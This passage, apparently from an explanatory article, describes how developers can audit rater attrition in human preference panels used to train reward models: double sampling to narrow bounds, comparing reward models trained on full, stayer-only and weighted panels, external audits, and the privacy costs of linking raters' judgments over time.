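Contacting some of the leavers again can narrow the range considerably. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, combine worst-case limits with a second attempt to reach a random sample of those missing. Suppose a developer picks 100 of the 464 leavers at random, offers them more money, and gets answers from 80, of whom 65% choose X. Only a fifth of the leavers' answers are then unaccounted for, and the range shrinks from 25–71% to about 49–58%, before sampling error. This is a good use of a small budget, except where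 raters left because the work distressed them.

### 6. Train reward models on different versions of the panel

The last step tests whether the panel changes measured in earlier steps affect the reward model. The developer trains three reward models on first-round comparisons, one using everyone who started, one using only the panelists who stayed, and one using those same stayers with weights applied. The developer then looks for prompts where the models give different responses the highest score.

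These are the gaps in reward score between X and Y for the two versions of the example:

| Training data | Leaving unrelated to taste within groups | Keenest supporters of X leave group A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who started | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Stayers, unweighted | −0.16 | −0.42 |
| Stayers, weighted by group | +0.20 | −0.20 |

If the weights work, the weighted model should match the one trained on everyone. If the two models differ, as in the last column, the weights don't account for something about the people who left.

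Some disagreement will be due to chance, so the developer should train each version several times and list only the prompts where the versions disagree consistently. The versions also need equal amounts of data. Otherwise the model trained on all 1,000 raters may be more accurate because it was trained on more comparisons.

Someone then has to read the list of disagreements. If most of them concern medical advice, for example, the developer can look for replacement raters or collect more judgments on that topic. The developer should also compare the models' predicted probabilities, because in the PAIR simulation a skewed panel made these less accurate but had little effect on which label the model chose.

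This test uses old judgments, so it can't measure later changes of mind or how people judge new kinds of responses. It also uses the original panel as the standard, even if that panel was unlike the public from the start. Auditors need a refreshment sample to detect those problems.

### Who could carry out the audit?

A developer can do most of this audit itself if its vendor supplies consistent rater identifiers and reasons for leaving, but outsiders usually can't. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and an account of how they gathered it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections are the largest of the recent human preference datasets published for models. Developers that want to publish more may be unable to, because standard contracts with data vendors often prohibit releasing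 the data.

Outsiders can test the finished model's behaviour, as in the proposed audit for the effects of distressed raters, but they can't trace what they find to the raters who left. A general description of the training data wouldn't help much either, because the data's size and sources could stay the same while half the raters changed.

Developers could publish the results of an audit without releasing individual judgments. Useful figures would include retention by cohort, reasons for leaving, first-round differences between leavers and stayers, and the worst-case range on important questions. Developers should publish these figures with the model they concern. Deng and colleagues note that survey researchers tend to publish their attrition checks separately from the research that uses the panel, which makes it hard to know whether the checks influenced the analysis.

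An audit by an independent auditor with confidential access would be more convincing than a developer's own. A developer could make its results look better by choosing traits that barely predict leaving, which pushes R towards 1, or by testing only questions on which everyone agrees. The auditor should choose the traits and questions before seeing the results.

#### The privacy cost

The audit requires the developer to link each person's judgments over time and keep them after that person leaves. Those records can reveal political or religious views, and a reason for leaving can reveal an illness. In a small cohort, even a published average may expose someone. For example, if only one German rater over 60 quit in March, the average for that group is that rater's own data.

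A vendor can reduce the risk by replacing names with codes, keeping the key away from the developer, and publishing only figures that cover a minimum number of people. But each person's code has to stay the same from round to round, or the developer can't compare people who left with those who stayed.

Deleting records can itself cause selective loss. If a company erases the ratings of everyone who closes an account, the audit will cover only those who stayed. Before deleting individual records, the company could save group totals, such as how often people who left that month had preferred the shorter answer. It could still compare leavers with stayers on that question, but not on questions nobody thought of before the deletion.
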